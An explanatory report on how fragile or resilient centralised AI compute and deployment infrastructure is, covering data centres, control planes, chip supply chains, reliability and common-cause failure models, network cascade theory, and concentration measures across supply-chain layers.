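# Fragility and resilience of centralised AI compute and deployment infrastructure

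## The infrastructure and three questions about its fragility

Advanced AI systems run on specialised chips in data centres, buildings full of computers with their own power and cooling equipment. A handful of companies own most of the chips, a few cloud providers rent them out, and the chips are made through a narrow supply chain. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, serves around a billion users through this infrastructure, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power, or "compute", behind AI. People disagree about how fragile the infrastructure is, partly because the word "centralised" covers several conditions that lead to different kinds of failure.

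### From a request to the power supply, and back to the chip factory

When someone types a question into a chatbot on a phone, the app looks up the service's address in the domain name system, the internet's directory. It then connects to the network edge, a set of servers in many cities that filter out attacks and forward ordinary traffic. A gateway checks the user's account and usage limits, and a load balancer sends the request to a data centre with spare capacity. There, a group of accelerators, chips built for neural network arithmetic, holds a copy of the model in memory. They compute the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the text returns by the same route.

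The control plane is a separate layer of software that configures, schedules and repairs the machines answering users' questions, but does not process the questions itself. It starts new copies of the model, moves work off broken servers and distributes settings and security keys. If it stops, machines already running can often carry on for a while, but operators cannot add capacity, change settings or replace anything that breaks.

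Cloud providers group their data centres into regions, each a cluster of sites in one area, and divide each region into availability zones, which they design to fail separately. Each zone is meant to be its own failure domain, the set of components that one fault can take down together. Separate buildings and power feeds can confine a fire to one zone, but a fault in a control plane that serves every zone can take down the whole region.

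The accelerators depend on cooling and electricity. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) describes a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceXAI, the AI arm of SpaceX. It has two generations of Nvidia chips, chillers, large fan arrays and a battery facility, as well as natural gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. SpaceXAI shares the site with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, so answering a question put to Claude may depend on turbines that a competitor installed.

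The accelerators come from a longer and slower supply chain. Nvidia, Google and a few others design them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks three manufacturing inputs: advanced logic circuits, memory, and the packaging that joins the two into a working unit. Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, which lets Epoch trace them through customs records (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) counts 14 layers and 137 elements in the full chain, and finds that government strategies tend to name the familiar end products and leave out materials, packaging and networking hardware.

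The parts of this chain operate on very different timescales. A request takes seconds. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years. New chip-making capacity also takes years, and the American think tank CNAS (2026) judged that chip production had become a binding constraint on the growth of AI compute.

### Why training gathers chips together and inference can spread them out

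To train a large model, developers spread it and its training data over thousands of chips. Each chip calculates how its share of the data should change the weights, the numbers that make up the model. The chips then combine these changes, and a large run repeats this exchange many times. No chip can start the next step until all have finished, so the slowest chip sets the pace. In the usual design, one failed chip stops the run, and engineers restart it from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the run's state, losing any work done since the save.

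Size makes this worse. If a chip ran for five years on average before failing, a job on one chip would rarely be affected, but a job on 100,000 chips would have a chip fail about every 26 minutes.

Firms pack training chips into one building or campus because the chips constantly exchange data, and links between distant sites are slower and carry less. This constraint is loosening, and Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes training across several buildings and campuses as a growing focus of the industry, with Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus as examples. Growth may force firms to spread training across sites anyway. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents, which is more than any single site has yet. This unit expresses any mix of chips as the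 number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak computing speed.

Inference runs the finished model for users. Each request occupies a small group of chips for a short time and does not depend on other requests, so an operator can keep copies of the model at many sites and redirect traffic from a site that fails. The remaining sites need spare capacity to handle that traffic. With three equal sites, each can run at no more than two-thirds of its capacity if the other two are to absorb the loss of one. With ten sites, the limit rises to nine-tenths. Using more sites therefore reduces the share of capacity that must be kept idle, but any idle share is expensive while chips are scarce.

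AI developers have a reserve that most online services lack, which is the chips they use for research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly evenly between inference and research (which includes training). In an emergency, the company could in principle pause research and use those chips to serve users, provided the fault had not affected the sites that house them.

### Concentration, homogeneity and hierarchical management

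Concentration means that a few sites, firms or countries hold a large share of capacity or supply. Chip packaging is concentrated in Taiwan, for example, so an earthquake or blockade there would affect nearly every buyer of advanced AI chips, even those that had carefully spread out their own data centres.

Homogeneity means that separate parts share the same design, software or supplier, so one fault can affect all of them. When supposedly independent parts fail together because of something they share, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Google's compute is fairly homogeneous even though it is spread over many sites. An Epoch AI listing of large data centres, some of them still under construction, has sixteen under Google's name, from Oregon to Ohio. Yet around three quarters of Google's compute comes from TPUs, chips of its own design, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s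 compute?*. A tornado would take out one site, but a flaw in the TPU or the software that drives it could appear at most of them in the same week. Homogeneity also extends across companies. The other large owners all rely mainly on Nvidia, so a customer who splits work between two of them may still be exposed to the same fault at both.

*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes satellite images of Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which show nearly identical three-storey buildings in each of its zones. If the interiors match too, a mistake in the cooling design would recur across the buildings. The uniformity would also make repairs easier, because one stock of spare parts would serve every building and a technician who had learned one would know the rest.

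Hierarchical management means that many machines take their instructions from one central layer of software or staff. It can exist without the other two properties. For example, a company could run three makes of chip in ten countries but schedule all of them from one control plane, and a wrong instruction from that layer would reach every machine. Operators build this layer because it lets a small team correct a setting on a hundred thousand machines in minutes.

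Concentration, homogeneity and shared control need different remedies. Opening more sites makes a firm's infrastructure less concentrated but no less homogeneous. Buying a second make of chip reduces homogeneity but does not remove the firm's dependence on a shared control plane.

### Measuring failure and repair

Fragility is how much service a system loses for a shock of a given size. Resilience is how much service survives a shock and how quickly the rest returns. The two measures can rank systems differently. For example, one service might lose 30% of its capacity when a site fails and recover in an hour, while another loses 5% and takes a month to recover. The first is more fragile, but the second loses 120 times as much capacity over the whole episode, measured in hours of full service.

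Restorability asks whether people can bring a failed system back at all, in what time, and with what staff, parts and data.

Engineers usually summarise reliability as availability, the fraction of time a system works:

$$\text{availability} = \frac{\text{mean time between failures}}{\text{mean time between failures} + \text{mean repair time}}$$

Here the time between failures counts only the hours of normal running. A year has 8,760 hours, so availability of 99% means losing 87.6 hours, 99.9% means losing about 8.8 hours, and 99.99% means losing about 53 minutes.

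A request needs every layer of the chain to work, so downtime in each layer adds to the total. If six layers are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, the whole chain is available about 99.4% of the time, which leaves about 52 hours of downtime a year.

The formula gives equal weight to preventing failures and to repairing them fast. A system that fails every 999 hours and takes one hour to repair scores 99.9%, as does one that fails every 9,990 hours and takes ten. A single ten-hour outage might affect a hospital very differently from ten one-hour outages. The average also doesn't measure how much of the system fails at once, and it assumes that every failure ends in a repair. If nobody can obtain a replacement part, there is no mean repair time to put into the formula, so restorability needs separate treatment.

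### The size of the system in late 2026

Colossus 2 is the largest AI data centre that Epoch AI tracks. A 27 November revision in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* raised its estimated power for computing hardware from 946 to 1,246 megawatts and its estimated compute to 1.475 million H100-equivalents. Before that revision, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) had ranked the New Carlisle site that Amazon built for Anthropic first, at about 1,037 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene third, at about 824. For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

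These are outside estimates, many based on the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. Epoch expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. That margin is wider than the gap between first and second place, so the trend is more certain than the ranking. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

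Even so, AI compute is spread across more than a few giant buildings. In September 2026, Epoch AI's database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, an average of about half a percent per site. The rest is at sites that are smaller or that Epoch has not yet mapped.

Ownership of AI compute is far more concentrated than its location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google holds around a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022. The best-known AI developers mostly rent their compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. At the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.2 million, and each owned very little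 of it. SpaceX has since begun renting capacity to both Anthropic and Google. Services that look like alternatives to a customer can therefore depend on the same compute owner, and sometimes on the same building.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. It puts the American share of new compute at 78% in the first half of 2026. The earlier *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gave the United States about 75% and China 15%, but it counted the performance of known large clusters, so the difference need not mean that China's share fell.

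Country shares also depend on whether one counts by where firms are headquartered or by where the activity takes place. Liu and Turobov link companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of the positions they count is hosted on Swiss territory. Vietnamese firms hold one position, while Vietnam hosts four. The count by territory is the relevant one for floods and power cuts, and the count by firm is relevant for bankruptcies and bad software updates.

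### Three questions and the rival answers

Is such a system more fragile than a diversified one? Those who think so argue that losing any one of a few large sites does great damage, and that shared designs and central control let a single fault spread. Those who disagree point out that large operators have better engineers, more spare capacity and faster repair, and that a system of many small operators would break down more often.

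The two sides are partly talking about different quantities, the average loss of capacity and the size of the worst losses. If every site failed equally often and independently, one large site and ten small ones with the same total capacity would lose the same amount on average, but the large site would lose it all at once and the small ones usually a tenth at a time. The case for large operators is that their sites fail less often, which can be measured. The case against them rests mostly on rare, very large losses, which a few years of good availability can neither confirm nor rule out. The comparison also depends on how the operators are set up, since one big firm may buy two makes of chip and split its control plane, while fifty small firms may all rent the same Nvidia servers.

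How far does the system depend on continuing investment and human work? The optimistic view is that the chips are already in place and paying customers can cover the running costs, so a collapse in investment would slow growth but leave existing services running. The opposing view is that hardware wears out, lenders want their money back, and the machines need daily maintenance by thousands of technicians and engineers. Some people expect AI to take over much of that labour. The extreme case, which does not exist today, would be self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems and machines that could maintain and reproduce themselves without human work.

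How hard it would be to restore the system depends on what failed. Software faults leave the buildings and chips intact, and operators can often reverse the change that caused them. The owner of a destroyed campus would have to find several hundred thousand accelerators in a market where demand already exceeds supply. Optimists reply that a developer who lost a site could rent compute elsewhere, since the frontier developers use only part of the world's AI compute, as Epoch AI notes. Renting would help after the loss of one campus, but much less if the fault lay in a chip design that the other sites shared, or if the chip factories had stopped.

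## Theoretical models of concentration, uniformity and central control

Engineers, network scientists, economists and sociologists have built models that bear on whether a concentrated, uniform or centrally run system is more fragile than a diversified one. By working out what follows from their assumptions, these models can show which facts the answer depends on, but the failure rates of real data centres must be measured.

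### One large site or ten small ones

Suppose a company can put all its capacity at one site, or a tenth of it at each of ten sites. Every site, large or small, has a 1% chance of total loss each year, independently of the others. The average loss is 1% of capacity a year either way. The company with ten sites has a bad year more often, since its chance of losing at least one of them is

$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 9.6\%$$

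Its chance of losing all ten in the same year is 0.01 to the tenth power, which is zero for practical purposes.

If there is also a 0.2% chance each year that a shared cause, such as a flaw in the chips every site uses, disables all the sites at once, the ten sites' chance of total loss rises from almost nothing to 0.2%. The single site is exposed to the same flaw, so its chance rises to about 1.2%. Spreading out still makes total loss a sixth as likely, but another ten sites would add almost no protection against it, because practically all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause.

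Which design is better depends on how harm grows with the capacity lost. The table gives the expected harm per year as a percentage of the harm from a total loss.

| How harm grows | One site | Ten sites | One site, with shared cause | Ten sites, with shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the loss | 1% | 1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| With the square of the loss | 1% | 0.11% | 1.2% | 0.31% |
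| In full as soon as any site fails | 1% | 9.6% | 1.2% | 9.7% |

Concentration matters when harm grows faster than the capacity lost. This might be true for a cloud provider's customers, because they could find a tenth of its capacity elsewhere but nowhere near all of it. By contrast, a training run that needs all ten sites at once would be safer in one place.

Spare capacity also favours the ten sites. If each runs at nine-tenths of its capacity, users notice nothing unless a second site fails before the first is restored. Ignoring the shared cause, the chance of losing two or more sites in a year is about 0.43%.

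The example assumes that large and small sites fail equally often, which defenders of large operators dispute. If the sites share no cause of failure and harm grows as the square of the loss, the single site would do as well as the ten with a yearly chance of loss of about 0.11%, so better engineering would have to make it nine times safer than a small site. If harm is proportional to the loss, any improvement in safety would favour the large site.

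### Failures that redundant parts share

Engineers usually estimate the effect of shared causes with the beta-factor model. K. N. Fleming introduced it in 1975, according to Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides on reliability. The factor β is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with its duplicates. If each of two components is out of action with probability p, the probability that both are out is

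$$P(\text{both fail}) = \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2$$

The term βp covers shared failures, and the squared term covers separate failures that coincide. With p at 0.5% and β at 10%, the probability that both components fail is about 0.052%, some 21 times the 0.0025% for two fully independent components. The shared term accounts for about 96% of the 0.052%.

A third identical component would barely help, because the shared term would stay at 0.05%. Reducing β from 10% to 1% while keeping two components would lower the result sevenfold, to about 0.0075%. Once an operator has one backup, removing something it shares with the original often improves reliability more than adding another copy.

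Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish the root cause of a failure from the coupling factor that exposes several components to it. Their coupling factors include shared hardware, software, location, maintenance staff and procedures. Two data centres with different chips can therefore still fail together if one team maintains both using the same manual. Humphreys's 1987 checklist for estimating β gives operating procedures more weight than either physical separation or similarity of design.

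Estimates of β are rough. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has a checklist that gives values from 0.5% to 5% for the logic units of industrial safety equipment and from 1% to 10% for sensors and valves. Humphreys' checklist gives values from 0.1% to 30%. Both rely on expert judgement, and the slides describe the scores in the IEC checklist as somewhat arbitrary. The IEC checklist also gives a lot of credit for using diverse equipment, although some industries avoid this because it adds complexity and makes maintenance mistakes more likely.

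Applying these ranges to AI data centres would be guesswork. Identical software may have a much higher β than identical valves, because an input that triggers a bug in one copy will trigger it in every copy that receives that input. Researchers have tested how far separately written programs avoid this. The model may also overestimate the damage to large groups, because it treats a shared cause as disabling every component. Engineers might stop a faulty update after it has reached only three sites out of ten.

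### The dispute over software monocultures

In 2003 Dan Geer, Bruce Schneier and other security specialists argued that software monocultures are dangerous, and that Microsoft, the largest creator of them, was the most dangerous company. A monoculture here means that most computers run the same software, so an attacker who finds one flaw can use it against all of them. The comparison is with the Irish potato famine of the 1840s, when a single disease destroyed a crop of genetically identical plants.

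In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, Birman and Schneider (2009) replied that this view is too simple. They had developed their case at a 2007 workshop for the US Air Force, which was about to standardise the software on its desktop computers. The workshop's report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), groups attacks by the weakness they exploit. Uniformity helps against attacks that exploit mistakes in how an administrator has set up a machine, because experts can check one standard configuration carefully, whereas in a varied collection some machine is probably set up wrongly. Uniformity worsens the damage from attacks that exploit bugs in the software itself. For attacks that exploit the trust machines place in one another, the report warns that a mixed network can give an attacker more ways in.

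The workshop's participants believed that configuration attacks were the most common, though they had no data to confirm it. They recommended that the Air Force go ahead with standardisation and add artificial diversity. This technique randomly rearranges a program's layout in memory each time it loads, without changing what the program does, so attacks that rely on finding something at a particular address usually fail.

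When such an attack fails, however, the program tends to crash, so the technique replaces a break-in with an outage. The report acknowledges that it does not help systems that must stay available. An AI company that used it might protect its model weights from theft and still lose its service to the same attack. The reply therefore addresses worries about continuity of service less well than worries about espionage.

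Schneier later revised his position in *Software Monoculture* (2010). He pointed out that the Storm worm infected at most ten million of more than a billion possible victims, and that computers with the same operating system still differed in their firewalls, updates and settings. He added that diversity is expensive and that one system secured by experts is safer than two run by less expert staff. He also argued that two varieties are little better than one, comparing them with the hundreds of kinds of potato that South American farmers grow.

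These points apply only partly to AI data centres. Large operators try to remove the kind of accidental variety that limited the Storm worm, because identical machines are easier to manage. Schneier's claim that two is little better than one also relies on a network being only as secure as its weakest part, which is true when an intruder needs only one way in. For continuity of service, however, two designs that each carry half the load behave like two independent sites, so a flaw that stops one leaves half the service running.

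Uniformity also has an advantage: one copy's failure can help protect the others. *Application Communities*, by Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis, proposes that copies of a program share the work of monitoring for faults and attacks, and that any copy that detects one alert the rest. This helps if the fault reaches the copies one after another, but does little if a central update delivers it to all of them in the same minute.

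### Hubs, mutual dependence and shared losses

The beta factor treats a shared cause of failure as external, while network models describe how a failure in one part spreads to others.

*Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared two simulated networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, every node had roughly the same number of links. In the other, most nodes had few links and a small number of hubs had very many. Removing 5% of the nodes at random from the network with hubs did not change the average path length between the remaining nodes. Removing the 5% with the most links doubled it, and the network broke into fragments once about 18% of the nodes had been removed in this way. In the network without hubs, removing the most-linked nodes had about the same effect as removing nodes at random.

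They got a similar result on a map of the internet with 6,209 nodes, each a separately run network. Removing 2.5% of the nodes at random had no effect on path length, while removing the most connected 2.5% more than tripled it.

The supply of AI chips also has hubs, such as Nvidia and the packaging plants in Taiwan. On this model, it should cope well with accidents at random suppliers and badly with an attack or blockade aimed at the hubs. But the model counts a node as working if a path still connects it to the rest. *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, a review of the field, notes that this kind of analysis covers only the pattern of links. It leaves out how much each link can carry, so a customer with a second supplier counts as connected even if that supplier has no chips to sell.

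Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, modelled two networks that depend on each other. Their example is a power grid whose stations need computers for control, and a computer network that needs electricity from those stations. Each node works only if its one partner in the other network works and it is still connected to the main cluster of its own network. Removing some power stations cuts others off from the main cluster, so those stop working too. Their partner computers then stop, which breaks up the computer network and disables more stations. The cascade continues until no more nodes fail.

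If links are random and each node has k of them on average, both networks collapse when the fraction of nodes that survive the initial damage falls below

$$p_c = \frac{2.4554}{k}$$

For a single network the threshold is 1/k. With four links per node, it keeps a main cluster until 75% of its nodes are removed, but the coupled pair collapses after the loss of about 38.6%. The collapse is also sudden. By the same formulas, removing 38% of the nodes leaves about 37% working, and removing 39% leaves none. In a single network, the same increase in damage would reduce the working share from 55% to 54%. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks*, a 2020 review, describes the same contrast between gradual decline in isolated networks and abrupt collapse in interdependent ones.

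Hubs make a single network more robust to random failure, but Buldyrev and colleagues found that they make a coupled pair of networks more vulnerable. A hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other, and it fails when that node fails.

Some AI infrastructure has mutual dependence of this kind. For example, a control plane may run on machines that it also manages, so each needs the other to recover. The numerical thresholds probably do not apply, though, because in the model every dependence is absolute and nothing is repaired. A data centre with batteries and generators can keep running through a power cut that would immediately stop its counterpart in the model.

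Links can also protect a system by spreading a loss thinly. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, studied when they do. In their model n banks owe one another money, and each has some cash to spare after paying its outside obligations, such as deposits and wages, which take priority over debts to other banks. A loss then strikes one bank. The outcome depends on whether the loss is larger than the spare cash of all the banks together:

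$$\epsilon^* = n(a - v)$$

Here a is each bank's available cash and v its outside obligations. If the loss is smaller than ε*, the safest arrangement is for every bank to owe every other bank the same amount, because many creditors share the loss and each can absorb its part. If the loss is larger, this arrangement is among the worst, and every bank fails. Groups of banks with only weak ties between them do better, because the loss stays in one group and falls partly on that group's depositors and other outside creditors.

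If ten banks each have one unit of spare cash and are all linked, a loss of 8 units at one bank ruins only that bank, but a loss of 12 ruins all ten. If the banks are split into two separate groups of five, either loss ruins five banks, so separation increases the damage from the smaller loss and reduces the damage from the larger one.

The result requires that debts between banks are large, that each bank owes and is owed the same total, and that nobody renegotiates debts or bails out a bank. It also depends on failure having a threshold. Acemoglu and colleagues note that in their related work on industries that supply one another, where effects pass along in proportion, how much total output fluctuates depends on how unequal the links are, not on how dense they are.

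Data centres that take over one another's traffic resemble the linked banks, with spare computing capacity in place of spare cash. They can absorb the loss of one site, but if several fail, the extra traffic may overload the rest. This can start a metastable failure, an outage that continues after its trigger has gone. The analogy is imperfect because an operator can refuse some requests. Users then bear part of the loss, much as the banks' outside creditors do in the model. An operator could also trade some protection against small failures for more protection against large ones by dividing its sites into groups that never take traffic from one another.

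### Approving changes centrally or locally

People and control software also cause failures by approving bad changes. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares ways of organising fallible decision-makers. In a hierarchy, a proposal needs approval at each level, whereas in a polyarchy any of several people can approve it alone.

In a simple example, two reviewers judge each proposed change independently, and each approves 10% of bad changes and 90% of good ones. If both must approve, as in a hierarchy, 1% of bad changes and 81% of good ones get through. If either can approve, the figures are 19% and 99%. The hierarchy therefore blocks an extra 18 percentage points of both bad and good changes, so it is better whenever the bad proposals would do more harm in total than the good ones would bring in benefits. If one proposal in a hundred is bad, the harm from a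 bad change has to be more than 99 times the benefit of a good one. A change that could stop every data centre a company owns might well meet that condition, but a change to one server would not.

The example leaves out how many services an approved change affects. Suppose ten separate operators each have one reviewer, who independently has a 10% chance of accepting the same bad change. On average, one operator accepts it and loses its service, and the chance that all ten accept it is one in ten billion. A central operator that needs approval from two such reviewers has only a 1% chance of accepting it, but then the whole system goes down. Central review therefore cuts the average loss to a tenth but makes total loss far more likely.

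The calculation also holds only if the reviewers make mistakes independently. If they rely on the same tests, the beta-factor formula applies to them as well. With β at 10%, the chance that both approve a bad change rises from 1% to about 1.8%.

*Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) found that the quality of managers varies more over time when the authority to appoint them is more centralised. A capable person at the top greatly improves the appointments that follow. This fits the site example, in which concentration made extreme outcomes more likely without changing the average.

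### Tight coupling and complexity

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that no arrangement of authority would work for some systems. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he classified technologies by two properties. A system is tightly coupled if its processes follow one another quickly, with little slack for anyone to step in. It is complex, in his sense, if its parts can interact in ways that its designers did not foresee and its operators cannot see. Tight coupling requires central control, because people have to respond at once and in a prescribed way, while complexity requires local control, because only those close to the problem can work out what is happening. Perrow argued that an organisation cannot do both well, and that serious accidents should therefore be expected in systems with both properties, such as nuclear plants.

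Researchers at Berkeley, among them Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, replied with studies of organisations that run dangerous technology with few accidents, including air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers. They found that authority shifts with the situation. A carrier has a strict chain of command in routine work, but a junior sailor who sees a hazard on the flight deck can halt operations. On this view, central and local control can coexist if an organisation trains constantly, keeps spare staff and makes a habit of reporting errors.

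The dispute is hard to settle with evidence. A good safety record may mean that an organisation has solved Perrow's problem, or that its rare accident has not happened yet. Perrow's categories are also loose enough that a defender of his theory can say, after any success, that the system was less complex or less tightly coupled than it looked. The political scientist Scott Sagan later examined the US command of nuclear weapons, which had never had an accidental detonation, and found a series of near misses that supported Perrow.

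AI infrastructure seems to be both tightly coupled and complex. Changes made through a central control plane spread within minutes, and few people can foresee how the many layers of software will interact. But operators can choose how tightly to couple it. If they send each change to 1% of the machines first and wait before going further, local staff have time to notice a problem and stop it. This delays the change, which matters when it is an urgent security fix.

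### Rebuilding from stable parts

The economist Herbert Simon addressed recovery with a parable in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, build watches of 1,000 parts, and customers keep interrupting them. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and an unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch. When a customer interrupts him, he loses only the unit he is working on.

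Suppose there is a 1% chance of interruption each time a watchmaker places a part. The expected number of placements needed to finish a unit of n parts is

$$\frac{0.99^{-n} - 1}{0.01}$$

Tempus, for whom n is 1,000, needs an average of about 2.3 million placements per watch. Hora must complete 111 units of ten pieces each, at about 10.6 placements per unit, or roughly 1,170 per watch. Simon roughly estimated that Hora would be about 4,000 times faster, but the exact calculation gives a factor close to 2,000. Without interruptions, Hora would be slightly slower, because he needs 1,110 placements and Tempus needs 1,000.

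Simon called such nested structures hierarchies, meaning units within units, which need no central command. A training run that saves checkpoints resembles Hora's method, because an interruption loses only the work done since the last checkpoint. Similarly, if engineers restarting a failed service can bring up storage, then the network, then the control plane, and each stays up by itself, a setback at one stage does not undo the earlier ones. If every component needs the others before it will start, the service has no stable intermediate stages, like Tempus's watches, and may be very hard to restart even though nothing is physically broken.

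The parable assumes that Hora knows how to assemble the watch, never runs out of parts, and can set a finished unit aside indefinitely without it decaying. An operator who had lost a data centre would also need replacement chips and people who knew how to install them.

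## Maps, surveys and official inquiries into who depends on whom

Having ten suppliers protects a customer only if they can fail separately, and modelling cannot establish whether they do. Economists have measured market shares, computer scientists have mapped the ties between organisations, analysts have surveyed data centre operators, and financial regulators have examined the suppliers that banks rely on. Together, their work shows that the AI supply chain has far fewer suppliers closer to its physical inputs, but it reveals much less about how often the dominant suppliers fail.

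### Concentration layer by layer

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the suppliers' market shares:

$$\text{HHI} = 10{,}000 \times \sum_i s_i^2$$

Here s_i is each supplier's market share, expressed as a fraction. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. Squaring gives large suppliers extra weight, so a market with one firm at 70% and three at 10% scores 5,200, while four equal firms score 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score, which is about 1.9 for the market with the 70% firm. US competition authorities treat any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

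Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, rated the layers of the AI supply chain on this scale, using figures as of July 2026. One layer is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an accelerator, which only three companies make. Another is extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, the machines that print the finest circuits. The table also gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score.

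| Layer | Largest share | HHI | Equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud services | 63% for the top three | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC, Taiwan) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML, Netherlands) | 10,000 | 1.0 |

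The two low scores are more doubtful than the high ones. The model-use score comes from OpenRouter, a service developers use to send requests to many companies' models. Chinese developers' models account for about 66% of its activity, and it doesn't include people who open ChatGPT directly. The cloud score is based on revenue from all cloud services, which may not match who holds the accelerators. The packaging score is 90 squared, or 8,100, because Akimitsu leaves out small suppliers that are grouped together in the data. Even if a single company held the other 10%, the score would rise only to 8,200.

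The score also depends on whether one counts firms or countries. The release of leading models scored about 490 by developer in 2025, but about 5,500 by developers' nationality in the first seven months of 2026, because nearly all the developers are American or Chinese. The count by developer is more relevant to a customer worried about one developer's bankruptcy, while the count by country is more relevant to one worried about export bans.

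### Losing an input and paying more for it

Akimitsu argues that the main danger of concentration in the upstream layers is losing an input altogether, rather than the price rises that usually worry economists. A price rise passes through to the finished product in proportion to the input's share of the cost, which is tiny for most of the minerals in computing hardware. If gallium made up a thousandth of a chip's cost, a tenfold rise in its price would make the chip 0.9% more expensive, but a factory with no gallium could not make the chip at all.

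Electricity is a partial exception, since it is the largest expense of running a model once the hardware is in place. But Akimitsu thinks access to electricity matters more than its price, because a typical new power plant in the United States waits about five years to connect to the grid. A market-share index cannot measure such limits on access.

The index also does not measure how quickly supply could return. Gallium and EUV scanners have almost the same score, but Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing aluminium and zinc operations could yield five times the world's current gallium production if their owners installed recovery equipment. That would require investment but no new mine. ASML is the only company that makes EUV scanners, so any replacement would first have to develop the machine.

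Failures at different layers also cause harm at different speeds. If TSMC's packaging plants stopped, deliveries of new accelerators would stop, but installed ones would keep running. If a large cloud provider's control plane failed, users could lose service the same day, even though the cloud layer has a much lower score. Upstream concentration therefore mainly threatens growth and the replacement of broken or destroyed equipment, and so affects restorability more than everyday availability.

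### A map drawn from public documents

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) tries to show who supplies whom, which market shares do not. The researchers searched Google, month by month from November 2022, for news of partnerships, deals and investments involving each of 36 developers of large models. A language model then extracted every relationship between two organisations from the pages. The resulting dataset draws on more than 13,000 documents and names about 9,700 organisations. Most of the analysis uses the 4,520 organisations that appeared at least three times and the 37,472 links among them.

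A manual check of 50 relationships found that every detail matched the source in 45 cases. In one case the language model had marked an agreed deal as proposed, and in four the source could no longer be checked. The extraction therefore seems reliable, and the larger doubts concern information missing from the documents.

Google has the most links (1,345), followed by Nvidia (1,163), Microsoft (1,031), OpenAI (981) and Anthropic (771). Cen and colleagues also computed a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of concentration, from each organisation's share of the relationships. The computing hardware part of the network is the most concentrated. Its 740 organisations are as concentrated as about 18 with equal shares would be, compared with about 28 for the 1,204 organisations in the models part.

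These figures show less concentration than Akimitsu's because they count relationships and ignore their size. The announcement of a small pilot project counts as much as a contract for a million chips. Cen and colleagues say that weighting by revenue would probably show more concentration. They also conclude that concentration is rising, since the best-connected tenth of organisations has generally held a growing share of the links since the end of 2023. But they report that the equivalent number of equal organisations has also grown, which suggests that concentration is falling.

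Cen and colleagues looked for chokepoints by sorting the network into communities, groups whose members deal mostly with one another, and counting each organisation's partners outside its own community. Google has 574, OpenAI 496, Microsoft 459 and Nvidia 443. In computing hardware, Nvidia leads with 165 to AMD's 48. They infer that the network is sensitive to the failure of these companies.

Counting a supplier's partners shows how many organisations its failure would affect, but not whether they could find a replacement, so it understates the importance of suppliers whose few customers have no alternative. TSMC, with 27 outside partners, ranks only eighth in computing hardware, behind Intel and OpenAI, and ASML is not in the top ten. Yet Akimitsu's figures suggest that losing either would be harder to repair than losing most of the companies ranked above them. TSMC comes first on another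 of the researchers' measures, which ranks organisations by how far upstream they are in the supply chain.

Because the map starts from 36 model developers, its coverage is densest around them and sparser for companies further removed. Even a firm that supplied cooling valves to half the world's data centres would appear only if a published English-language article linked it to a company already on the map. The map omits private contracts, and about 80% of its links, counted month by month, rest on a single document. It can reveal a dependence that a customer had not noticed, but the absence of a link is weak evidence that two companies are independent.

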